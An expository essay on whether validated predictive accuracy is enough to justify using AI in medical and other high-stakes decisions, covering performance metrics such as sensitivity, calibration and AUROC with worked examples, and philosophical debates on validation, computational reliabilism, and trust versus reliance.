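# Whether Predictive Accuracy Is Enough to Justify Using AI in High-Stakes Decisions

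## What accuracy measures, and how trust differs from reliance

Predictive AI systems estimate facts that nobody yet knows for certain, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of them learn from many past cases with known outcomes. On many tests their estimates now match or beat those of professionals, and hospitals, courts and public agencies use them in decisions that can put people's lives, health or liberty at risk. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether accuracy is enough to justify that use. They disagree partly because "accuracy" covers several different quantities, and partly because it is unclear what the accuracy is supposed to justify.

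In February 2025, Louie Quiros, 45, came to a New York emergency room after four days of worsening breathlessness. His chest X-ray was normal. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a routine recording of the heart's electrical activity, was abnormal but pointed to no clear diagnosis. He had recently breathed wildfire smoke in California, and the doctors sent him home with asthma medicine. According to The Star's *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem* (2026), researchers were running all of the hospital system's ECGs through an AI program called EchoNext, which flagged his for possible severe heart damage. They called him back a week later for an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart. It showed that his heart was pumping out only 10% of its blood with each contraction, and he eventually needed a transplant.

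The outcome vindicates the flag. It is weaker support for acting on flags in general, since people called back unnecessarily rarely become case reports. American doctors can now submit an ECG to EchoNext free of charge through a medical chatbot, and a doctor who gets a flag back has to decide what to do before anyone knows the outcome. She has some impressive test results to go on. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* describes a comparison over 3,200 ECG reviews in which EchoNext scored 77% at identifying structural heart disease (damage to the heart's muscle or valves, for example). Cardiologists scored 64% working alone and 69% when they could see the AI's output. The hospital developed EchoNext and has invested in the company that sells it. ICNS also points out that the cardiologists judged the ECGs without the full medical history and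 physical examination they would normally have. And the doctor has no explanation of why the system flagged this particular ECG.

### What the scores measure

NewYork-Presbyterian's announcement describes the 77% figure in one place as "detection accuracy" and in another as the share of disease that EchoNext identified. Those are different quantities, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

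Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through the standard measures using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their data cover 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. Suppose surgeons treat any estimate of 10% or more as high risk. ADNEX then flags 578 women, 414 of them with cancer, and clears 316, of whom 20 have cancer. All the common scores come from those counts:

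- *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Here it is 414 of 434, or 95%.
- *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who really have the condition: 414 of 578, or 72%.
- *Accuracy*, in the narrow sense, is the share of all outputs that are correct: 710 of 894, or 79%.

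A higher threshold would flag fewer women, which tends to raise specificity and lower sensitivity. So these numbers depend on both the model and the threshold somebody chose.

Sensitivity and specificity start from people whose true condition is already known, and a doctor deciding what to do never has that information. She has a flag and wants to know how likely it is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested. Take an invented test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it to 1,000 people in each of two clinics:

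| | Clinic where 20% have the disease | Clinic where 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 | 18 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Flags that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |
| All outputs that are right | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

The test is equally accurate in both clinics, but a patient it flags is probably sick in the first and probably healthy in the second. Healthy people so outnumber sick ones in the second clinic that wrongly flagging 10% of them produces more false flags than correct ones.

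REDMOD is a model that looks for early pancreatic cancer in CT scans that doctors had originally read as showing no sign of it. GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* gives its sensitivity as 73.0%, against 38.9% for two specialist radiologists, and its specificity as 81.1%. Cancer was more common in the test set than it would be even among high-risk patients in practice, and the developers have not yet tested REDMOD at a realistic rate. If one scanned patient in a hundred had a hidden cancer, those figures imply that about 4% of flagged patients would have it. That fourfold rise in risk may well be worth following up, but a flagged patient would still probably not have cancer, even though the model is nearly twice as sensitive as the radiologists.

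EchoNext looks much better on this measure. When its developers ran it on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, it marked about 9% as high risk. Roughly half of those patients later had the scan, and nearly three-quarters of the people scanned had structural heart disease. That proportion only approximates the positive predictive value, because the other half were never scanned and doctors may have chosen to scan the patients who already looked ill.

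Narrow accuracy is also misleading when a condition is rare. If 1% of people have a disease, a test that answers "no" for everyone is right 99% of the time but finds none of the cases. The invented test above would catch nine of every ten cases in the same population, yet its accuracy would be only 90%. Van Calster and colleagues note that the rarer the condition, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by calling everyone low risk.

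Many studies therefore report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which uses no threshold. It is the chance that the system ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. ADNEX has an AUROC of 0.91. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although the estimate for even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall far below the threshold for extensive surgery.

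The missing property is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases to which it gives a 20% probability turn out positive. A model can rank patients well without being well calibrated. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, the public version of EchoNext, on the records of 45,878 patients from a hospital that had no part in its development (*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*). For structural heart disease as a whole, the AUROC was 0.79 and the probabilities were close to the truth. For the individual conditions, the probabilities were far too high. The average estimated chance of a significant build-up of fluid around the heart was 39%, but only 0.6% of the patients had one. The model still ranked patients for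 that condition about as well as it had on its developers' own test data, where the probabilities were also inflated. A simple correction, using only how common each condition had been in the training data, removed most of the error. Without it, a doctor could use the outputs for individual conditions to decide whom to examine first, but not to judge how likely a patient is to have the condition.

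### Opacity, validation, and the difference between reliance and trust

None of these measures requires anyone to look inside the system. That matters because there is often little to be learned there. EchoNext is a convolutional neural network, a type of model that, as Physics World explains, scans the ECG in small segments and assigns numerical weights to what it extracts from them. An engineer could print out every one of those numbers and still be unable to tell Quiros's doctors what in his ECG had set off the flag. A system is *opaque*, or a black box, when people cannot follow its route from input to output in this way. (Much human expertise is opaque too. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and struggle to say how.)

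People can check an opaque system's answers through *validation*, which means testing the system against known outcomes. Internal validation uses patients from the same population that supplied the training data, while external validation uses patients from another place, period or setting where the system might be used, as Otabor and colleagues did. External results are more informative for a hospital considering a purchase, since its patients, machines and record-keeping will differ from the developer's.

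A doctor who acts on a validated output is at least *relying* on the system, because she is acting on the expectation that it will perform as needed. She may or may not also *trust* it. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, illustrate the difference with a bridge, which we rely on, and a colleague, whom we trust. A bridge that collapses has failed, but a colleague who lets us down may have betrayed us, because the colleague had made a commitment. Most philosophers accordingly treat trust as reliance plus something more, though some define it as reliance with little checking. Researchers who run experiments on people working with AI use the words differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) explains that for them, trust is an attitude that people report and reliance is behaviour that an observer can measure. On either usage, a person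 can rely on a system without trusting it, as when a nurse dislikes and doubts a system but follows it because her hospital requires her to.

### Believing, acting and deploying

If the validation is good, it might justify three different things, which arguments about AI in medicine often conflate. A doctor might *believe* the output that this man probably has structural heart disease. She might *act* on it in his case by calling him back for a scan. Or a hospital might *deploy* the system as a policy, running it on every ECG and scanning everyone it flags.

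The view that accuracy is sufficient makes a different claim about each:

- **Belief.** Good evidence that a system is accurate for patients like this one is all a doctor needs in order to believe its output, with as much confidence as the evidence supports.
- **Action.** The same evidence is all she needs in order to act on the output for this patient, without an explanation of it or an independent judgement that agrees.
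- **Deployment.** Evidence of accuracy across the relevant population is all an institution needs in order to put the system into routine use.

Somebody can accept one of these and reject another. In the invented clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, a doctor whose patient is flagged should believe that the patient is probably healthy, but she may still be right to order a scan if the scan is harmless and the disease is deadly. Conversely, a surgeon may be 90% sure that a patient has cancer and still refuse to operate without a biopsy. Hanhart and Zohar accept that there can be good grounds for confidence in a system across a population, but deny that those grounds settle what to do for a particular patient.

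Deploying a model raises considerations that a single decision does not. Calling one man back takes one scan, but scanning everyone EchoNext marked as high risk among those 85,000 patients would have taken more than 7,000, and each would have made some other patient wait longer. Pierre Elias, the cardiologist who led EchoNext's development, told the reporters that sending every abnormal ECG for a scan would "probably bankrupt healthcare", which is why he wants a system that picks out the ones that matter. Deployment also changes how doctors treat people, and van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model can keep predicting well after deployment while its use makes patients worse off. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination (the ability to rank patients, which AUROC measures) and good calibration do not together show that a model should guide decisions, and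 that no AUROC value marks the point at which a model becomes useful.

Each version of the claim can also be absolute or comparative. In the absolute form, a system is good enough once it passes a fixed mark, such as 95% sensitivity. In the comparative form, it is good enough once it is more accurate than the alternative. Hatherley quotes several statements of this kind in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, which argues that accuracy cannot amount to trust. The ethicist Alex John London makes accuracy "relative to viable alternatives" a central concern for anyone seeking stakeholders' trust. Bjerring and Busch hold that a practitioner who knows of a more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable source should "align her verdicts with those of the source". The comparative form is easier to defend. A score of 77% in a matter of life and death is easier to accept when the specialists scored 64%. The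 comparative form also guards against adopting a high-scoring system when a better or simpler option already exists.

A model can be compared with a fixed policy as well as with a doctor. For ADNEX, one such policy is to give extensive surgery to every woman with a tumour. Compared with that policy, using the model at its 10% threshold spares 296 women an operation they did not need but misses 20 cancers. That threshold implies that finding one cancer is worth up to nine unnecessary operations. At that rate, the 20 missed cancers count as much as 180 unnecessary operations, so the model is still the better option, but by less than its AUROC of 0.91 might suggest. A surgeon who considered a missed cancer as bad as 15 unnecessary operations would use a lower threshold. If the threshold stayed at 10%, that surgeon would do better to operate extensively on everybody.

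Even when the alternative to an AI is a doctor, the comparison depends on which doctor. Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, told the same reporters that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have ordered the scan based on Quiros's ECG, but that it is all too easy to overlook in a busy emergency room. Elias was less sure, saying that reading such severe heart failure from the ECG of an otherwise healthy 45-year-old would be "shocking". If Mehran is right, EchoNext did better than the care Quiros actually received, but not necessarily better than a cardiologist with time to think would have done.

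## The case that validated accuracy is enough

In 1983 the computer scientist William Swartout argued that medical software should be able to justify its advice, as people generally expect experts to do. A doctor who consults a specialist can ask whether the specialist considered some symptom and how much it mattered, and a program should be able to answer the same questions. The best-known reply came in 2019 from Alex John London, the ethicist who wants systems judged against "viable alternatives". London agrees that the demand makes sense in some fields. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge needs a particular beam, and her explanation is good evidence that the bridge will stand, because engineers know most of what matters about materials and loads and can calculate the rest to within a known margin. London argues that doctors are rarely in that position, so requiring their software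 to explain its advice can lead to more deaths.

### Why London puts testing before explanation

Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, and London describes the reason it works as still uncertain. A randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, can show that a drug helps without showing how.

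Doctors have also done much harm by acting on theories that sounded right. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that this was false. Doctors also gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, based on a theory about how cancer drugs act that turned out to be wrong. Researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them, but stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying at higher rates. Such failures are routine. According to figures London cites, about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the large final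 trials fail there. Most of those drugs had a plausible theory behind them.

London also compares AI with doctors. Patients are often older or sicker than the people in the relevant trials, or have several diseases at once, so a doctor has to judge how far the published results apply to them. She may not be able to say exactly which facts led to her decision, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. She can usually give reasons if asked, but she may have thought of them afterwards. *Medical black boxes and AI explainability*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, points out that physicians trust one another's judgments anyway. London thinks software has an advantage over doctors because its developers can more easily test it on thousands of old cases, count its mistakes and improve it.

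The conclusion follows from the harm that inaccurate predictions do to patients. Suppose an opaque model finds 95% of cancers and a simpler, more intelligible one finds 90%, with the same number of false alarms. For every 1,000 patients with cancer, a hospital that chooses the simpler model will miss 50 more cases. It needs a good reason to accept that, and it might have one. But London writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" if no benefit offsets the loss.

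He also doubts that looking inside a model would help as much as people expect. In one set of hospital records, a negative cocaine test went with a higher chance that the patient would be readmitted. A doctor who learns that a model uses this fact knows something about the model, but she does not know why the two go together or what she could do to keep the patient out of hospital. Worse, an intelligible list of factors can tempt people to treat correlations as causes and to use the model for purposes nobody has tested. (London reads a well-known pneumonia model, which rated patients with asthma as low-risk, as a case of this kind of misuse.)

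The argument has limits, though, some of which London states. It applies where people understand the underlying causes poorly, so it would not excuse an engineer who could not explain why a bridge will hold. It also counts only against a blanket preference for simpler models, since choosing a simple model does not make diagnosis worse when it is as accurate as an opaque one.

The examples are also limited because nearly all of them are treatments, which researchers tested by seeing what happened to patients. A surgeon performing radical mastectomies had a plausible reason to expect her patients to benefit. So does a hospital that buys an accurate detector, since it seems obvious that finding more disease will make people healthier. If the mastectomy story is a reason to distrust plausible expectations until somebody tests them, it is also a reason to distrust the hospital's. Aspirin is unusually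 easy to judge because a patient soon knows whether her headache has gone, whereas a doctor who accepts an AI's all-clear may not find out for years that it was wrong. These precedents therefore support using opaque tools that have been shown to help patients much more than they support using tools that have only scored well on a test.

### The conditions London attaches

London does not in fact ask anyone to adopt a system on the strength of its test scores. He wants several things in place:

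- Researchers should compare the system with the alternatives, including the doctors who now make the same decision, in well-designed studies.
- Developers should name the task for which they have validated it, much as a drug's label names the conditions it treats, and regulators should discourage other uses. The validation should cover several data sets that reflect the variety of real settings, and developers should look for the limits beyond which accuracy breaks down.
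- Before routine use, researchers should run prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the time of the decision, against standard care. The trials should measure clinically meaningful end points, meaning results that matter to patients, such as survival.
- Once the system is in use, hospitals should audit it and reassess its accuracy as patients and practices change.

This is much more than accuracy on a test set. The comparison of EchoNext with the cardiologists comes close to meeting the first condition, but not the third, because it measured how well each read ECGs and not what happened to patients afterwards.

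Others have reached similar conclusions. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), an article on a statistics blog, reports that Babic and colleagues accept a reliable black box when little is at stake, but in high-stakes medicine they want well-designed clinical trials of safety and effectiveness rather than explanations of the algorithm. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) applies the point about named tasks to drugs designed with AI's help. It argues that a model's prediction that a drug will work is not evidence that the drug helps patients, and that the FDA, the American drug regulator, should test whether a model is credible for the specific decision it supports.

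### The Validation View and the comparison with drugs

The philosopher Sune Holm (2023) states this position as an explicit principle, the Validation View, in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. Under this view, a clinician may justifiably base decisions on a black-box system's output if validation has shown that the system meets the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. Under the rival Explanation View, such use is justified only if the output is explained. Holm sides with the Explanation View where doctors and patients decide on treatment together, but he accepts that validation may be enough in some other cases.

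How plausible the Validation View is depends on the standard of validation and on what Holm means by "using its output in decision-making". Holm quotes the view's supporters as wanting thorough testing across many diverse populations, evidence that patients' outcomes improve, and evidence that no marginalised group suffers disproportionately. A system that met this standard would be supported by much more evidence than a good AUROC. A doctor uses an output in a weak sense when she treats it as one piece of evidence among several, and in a strong sense when she does what it recommends. The Validation View is hard to reject in the weak sense but much more contentious in the strong one, because a recommendation to operate depends on what the patient wants as well as on what the scan shows.

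Supporters of this view rely heavily on a comparison with drugs. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms are unknown, because randomised trials have shown that they work. They argue that an AI system that passes equally rigorous tests should be just as acceptable.

Ratti and Zuchowski (2025), in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, reconstruct the argument that trials can validate AI as they validate drugs. In both cases, the argument goes, people have found an association (between a pill and recovery, say, or a pattern of pixels and cancer), have no adequate theory to explain it, and cannot follow the process that produces it. Trials can nevertheless establish that drugs work, so they should be able to do the same for AI. This reasoning resembles the philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that the other planets may well be inhabited because they are like the Earth in many ways.

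However, Ratti and Zuchowski point out that drug trials succeed despite drugs being opaque and poorly understood, not because of it, so finding the same three features in AI does not guarantee that the same trials will succeed there. They suggest treating drug testing as a source of ideas instead. In the 1950s the physicist George Gamow treated the relation between DNA and the building blocks of proteins as a problem of translating between two alphabets. The comparison gave biologists new methods to try, though it proved nothing about cells. Drug trials could help AI researchers in the same way, provided the researchers check which methods carry over.

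A useful idea from London's work with Jonathan Kimmelman on how drugs reach patients is that a molecule helps only at a certain dose, on a certain schedule, alongside certain other treatments, and in certain patients. Much of drug development consists of finding those conditions and the limits outside which the drug stops being useful. Researchers end up validating the drug together with those conditions, and a doctor who prescribes it has to judge whether they fit her patient.

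Ratti and Zuchowski propose an equivalent package for AI. It would specify who should operate the system, on what hardware and with what kind of data, how well it performed, how its developers traded missed cases against false alarms, and what the system is for. They distinguish a tool's immediate effect from its purpose. An electric screwdriver's effect is to turn screws, and it can do that perfectly well without achieving its purpose, which might be to hang a painting. Similarly, a classifier's effect is to label scans correctly, but whether that helps anyone depends on what the hospital does with the labels.

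They also separate two kinds of reliability that a single score doesn't distinguish. A system may perform well under the conditions in which its developers built and tested it without giving a hospital good reason to expect the same performance under its own conditions. Drugs raise this problem too, but AI can fail in additional ways. A model that learned to recognise COVID-19 from early patients' symptoms could get worse as the virus mutated and the symptoms changed, and if the model is opaque, its users may not know that it was relying on those symptoms.

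AI can still be tested in trials. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one in which researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women having mammograms either to the usual two human readers or to reading supported by AI. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection in the two groups, with much less work for the readers in the AI group. The trial tested an AI system together with the people using it in a screening programme, which is the kind of package that drug researchers validate. So the drug comparison supports the Validation View as long as "validated" means validated for a particular use, and approval isn't treated as permanent or as covering every hospital that installs the software.

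### Computational reliabilism

London argues mainly from the history of medicine. Other philosophers have argued for the same conclusion from the theory of knowledge, asking what could justify believing an answer when nobody can check how it was reached. The question arose earlier for computer simulations, such as those of epidemics and the climate, which run through far more steps than any human could follow. Durán and Formanek (2018) answered it in *Grounds for trust* with a theory they call computational reliabilism.

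Durán and Formanek start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example was an espresso machine that makes you a good cup today. You can expect another tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if it is unreliable and today's cup was luck. Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations. They argue that a belief based on a simulation is justified if the simulation is reliable, whether or not the person who holds the belief can see how the simulation works. A reliable simulation can make mistakes, but it must produce trustworthy results most of the time.

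In Goldman's original theory she does not need to know that the process is reliable, either. It just has to be. Somebody reading an accurate thermometer has justified beliefs about the temperature even if she has never checked the thermometer. That is little use to a hospital deciding which system to buy, and Durán and Formanek add a requirement to deal with it: a researcher who considers a method of checking reliable must be able to give reasons for thinking so. This threatens to go on for ever, since each reason might need checking in turn, and they admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. They do say where the reasons come from, and list four sources, which later writers call reliability indicators:

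1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical problem its designers set it. Validation compares its results with the real world.
2. Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. One team compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that moved whole populations between regions. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second put the share of people infected 5% to 10% higher.
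3. A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Techniques that have worked, or failed, in earlier programs give some indication of how they will do in a new one.
4. Expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions that go into a model and judge whether its results fall within a believable range.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak on its own, since experts can be idiosyncratic, and verification and validation stronger because they rest on mathematics. But they offer no way to measure the strength of each or combine them, and the order can change. In climate science, where validation data are scarce, they think researchers have to rely more on expert knowledge.

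Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medical AI. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses for different types of cancer in a way medical staff cannot follow. If the four indicators show that dose-AI is reliable, then on this theory the staff are justified in believing that the dose it gives is right. Durán and Jongsma think that demanding an explanation would help little, because the explanation would usually come from another program, and the staff would then need a reason to believe that program too.

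Critics of the article questioned how much the theory achieves. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma attribute some of the resistance to "a practice too deeply rooted in transparency". That may be true, but it does not answer the criticism, and their own position on transparency is slightly inconsistent. They argue that computational reliabilism does not need transparency, but then suggest adding it as a further indicator, and at one point call it necessary for establishing that a black box is reliable. The simplest way to reconcile these claims is to say that some knowledge of how a system works is useful evidence of its reliability, but that a doctor does not need an explanation of every output.

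They say much more clearly that reliability is not sufficient for acting on an output, though they consider it necessary. They give the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If it predicts a raised risk, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can be equally confident in the prediction, but they disagree about which mistake would be worse. A more accurate algorithm would narrow that disagreement only by making one of the mistakes rarer.

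The same problem arises in the chemotherapy example, where a higher dose may kill more of the tumour but make the patient sicker. A patient who wants as much time as possible and a patient who mainly wants to avoid suffering might reasonably choose different doses, so there may be no single right dose for dose-AI to identify. The staff can be justified in believing what it predicts about each dose, but they also need to talk with the patient to choose between them. Computational reliabilism is thus a defence of the claim that good evidence of accuracy is enough to justify believing an output. Its best-known advocates in medicine reject the claim that such evidence is enough to justify acting on it.

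Durán has since distanced the theory from accuracy in another way. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, he discusses a system that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 730 of which showed people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The system reached an AUROC of 0.954, which Durán describes as being right about 95% of the time, although that is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang randomly shuffled the labels and retrained the system, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing its classifications, because they have no connection with anything that psychologists, sociologists or lawyers know about crime.

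A supporter of the Validation View could reply that this system was just badly validated. Durán himself doubts that it would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces, and London would have required testing it on one. The reply has merit, but further testing of the same kind would only compare the system's answers with more labels. Those labels record who has been convicted or is wanted, which depends on the police and the courts as well as on who has committed a crime. Somebody has to decide whether the labels mean what the users think they mean, and an accuracy score can't settle that.

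### Whose reliability, and how much of it

So far, "reliable" has described the computer. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, support computational reliabilism in general but think this is a mistake. The theory is supposed to justify people's beliefs, and a person has to interpret the computer's output to form a belief. Their main example is a robot that helps emergency workers explore dangerous places, such as a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore contribute to a reliable way of forming beliefs in one person and an unreliable one in another.

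The point also applies to medicine. EchoNext-Mini's probabilities for individual heart conditions are inflated. A doctor who knows this will not take them literally, but one who uses the same software without knowing it may tell a healthy patient that he is quite likely to be seriously ill.

Schmidt and Blatt's second objection is that the theory does not specify how often a process must be right to count as reliable. They argue that this depends on the stakes, using a standard example from philosophy. You plan to pay in a cheque on Friday, see a long queue, and remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. If missing the deadline would mean only a small fine, it seems fair to say that you know the bank will be open tomorrow. If missing it would be disastrous, you seem not to know until you have checked, even though your evidence is the same. By the same reasoning, a robot's map of radiation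 and a diagnostic system both need a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable than a tool whose errors harm nobody.

The best reply to the objection about users is to accept it, and Durán already partly does so. In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), written mainly to answer a worry about rare but serious errors, he says that the relevant process includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain the algorithm. He also counts clinical trials among the indicators of reliability. Schmidt and Blatt complain that he does not work out the consequences, but they provide much of what is needed by distinguishing how often a computer's results are correct from how often its users end up with true beliefs. A reliabilist can say that a doctor's belief is justified only if users end up with true beliefs often enough. This keeps the reliabilist definition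 but extends "process" to cover the doctor as well as the machine. A developer's test results are then no longer enough, because they measure only how often the computer is correct. Supporters of the Validation View should accept this, since London's prospective trials would measure what happens when real clinicians use a system, including the effects of their misunderstandings.

A different reply to the objection about stakes is to deny that they change what you are justified in believing. The evidence that the bank opens on Saturdays is just as good in both versions of the story, but in one of them it would be reckless to drive home without checking. Likewise, a doctor can be justified in being 95% confident of a diagnosis whether the disease is trivial or deadly. The stakes matter when she decides what to do about it. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that philosophers disagree about this,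 and the reply fits well with Durán and Jongsma's separation of belief from action. But somebody still has to decide how accurate a system must be before doctors act on it, and computational reliabilism supplies no figure. That figure depends on how bad people think each kind of mistake is, as it did for the ovarian tumour model.

Few doctors could carry out any of these checks themselves. Schmidt and Blatt therefore give a large role to certifiers, independent institutions that test systems to agreed standards and look at how people use them. To know what kinds of error to look for, the certifiers would need some knowledge of a system's internals, such as its main components, the important design choices and the problems its developers foresaw. A doctor would need to know only the system's limits and the certifiers' verdict. When she acts on a flag from a certified system, she relies on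 the people who tested it as well as on the software.

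## Whether AI systems can be trusted or only relied on

Suppose a certified system gives a doctor a badly wrong output, and she learns that the testers skipped half the checks they had promised. She could reasonably feel betrayed by the testers, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by the software. Some philosophers conclude that people can rely on an AI system but never trust it, however accurate it becomes. Others reply that this sets too high a standard for trust, or that nobody needs to trust the system.

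How much accuracy can justify depends on whether doctors and patients need to trust an AI system or only rely on it. Good evidence of accuracy may be most of what they need to rely on it, but on many accounts no test result is enough for trust.

### What trust adds to reliance

Hatherley explains the difference between trust and reliance with two stories. Stan is planning a burglary. For a month he has watched Jane, a wealthy homeowner, leave home at nine every Monday and return at seven, and he is relying on her to do the same next Monday. Brendan has a painful chronic illness, which Dr Smith has helped him manage for 15 years. The pain has become much worse, so he makes an appointment, confident that she will find some way to relieve it. Both men depend on somebody to behave as she has before, but only Brendan trusts that person. Stan merely relies on Jane's routine, and he would have no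 grounds for complaint if she stayed at home.

Philosophers disagree about what Brendan's attitude has that Stan's lacks. In 1986 Annette Baier proposed that trusting someone means relying on her goodwill towards you, rather than on her habits or her fear of punishment. In 1996 Karen Jones described trust as optimism about someone's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that she will be moved by the thought that you are counting on her. Russell Hardin argued that you trust somebody if you believe that she takes your interests into account because they are yours, so that her interests "encapsulate" them.

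For Katherine Hawley, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet that commitment. Suppose Dr Smith finds Brendan tiresome and treats him well only because she agreed to when he joined her practice. Hawley could say that Brendan is right to trust her, which is harder for Jones to say. Hawley can also explain why not trusting someone is different from distrusting her. Brendan neither trusts nor distrusts a stranger on the bus to treat his pain, because the stranger never made a commitment to treat it.

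Many critics of "trustworthy AI" think that AI systems, unlike doctors, can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), who reject this view in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, compare the mistake these critics see in calling AI trustworthy to attributing emotions to a table.

Accuracy still matters on these accounts, because a well-meaning doctor who usually gets the diagnosis wrong is little use to a patient. But accuracy cannot make up for a missing motive or commitment. Hardin wrote that he would not, in the usual sense, trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one designed to discover and serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily.

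### The case for relying without trusting

Hatherley concludes from accounts of this kind that medical AI systems cannot have goodwill towards a patient or care about her interests, because they have no motives, and that they cannot take on obligations. When a patient trusts a clinician to do something, the clinician acquires a duty to try to do it, provided she knows about the trust and is competent to act on it. A dermatologist does not acquire a duty to remove a friend's wisdom teeth just because the friend trusts her to. Nobody can sensibly blame an AI system for failing in such a duty. If it misses a disease and the patient dies, people will blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley compares trusting an AI with trusting the sun to rise in the east, since we can be supremely confident that it will rise there without trusting the sun.

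Hatherley thinks the distinction between trust and reliance matters because patients could lose a trusting relationship with their doctors. As long as an AI system is a tool like a stethoscope, patients can still trust the doctor who interprets it. Once the system is better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors ought to defer to it, and patients then really depend on the system. Patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to their treatment, and Hatherley also considers the relationship valuable in itself. Greater accuracy makes this problem worse, because doctors have no duty to defer to a mediocre system.

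It is less clear how much trust patients would lose. Doctors already defer to blood tests, and patients do not seem to trust their doctors less for it. Patients also trust their doctors to order the right test, tell them the truth about the result and help them decide what to do. Whether patients would keep that trust if their doctors used a very accurate AI depends on how much of this work the doctors still do. Hatherley warns that patients could lose trust but offers no evidence that they would.

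*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) also concludes that AI systems cannot be objects of trust. It sorts theories of trust into three groups. Affective accounts, such as those of Baier and Jones, require goodwill. Normative accounts require that the trusted person ought to do what is expected and can be blamed if she does not. Rational accounts require neither and treat trust as a calculation about whether somebody will perform, whatever her motives. People can trust AI in this third sense, because they can be confident in a system, think it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes, but Ryan argues that this is reliance rather than trust.

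Ryan supports this with a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they may confidently predict that he will continue. If he stopped, they might be disappointed but not betrayed, because they never trusted him. On a rational account of trust, they do trust him because his record is good, and Ryan takes this to show that the account is wrong.

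An AI system might seem more like a person than a lift or a laptop does, because it makes decisions. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a driverless car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, so he tells Johnny to drive through a red light. Johnny refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down, but he accepts that it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betraying him, since its programming left it no choice.

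Ryan also borrows Onora O'Neill's argument that competent people with the same information about someone's past performance should reach similar conclusions about how reliable she is, but need not agree about whether to trust her. People make peace treaties with enemies who have broken their word before, even though that record would hardly support a confident prediction. Validation clearly concerns reliability rather than trust, so two hospitals with similar patients and the same trial results for the same system should largely agree about how far to rely on it.

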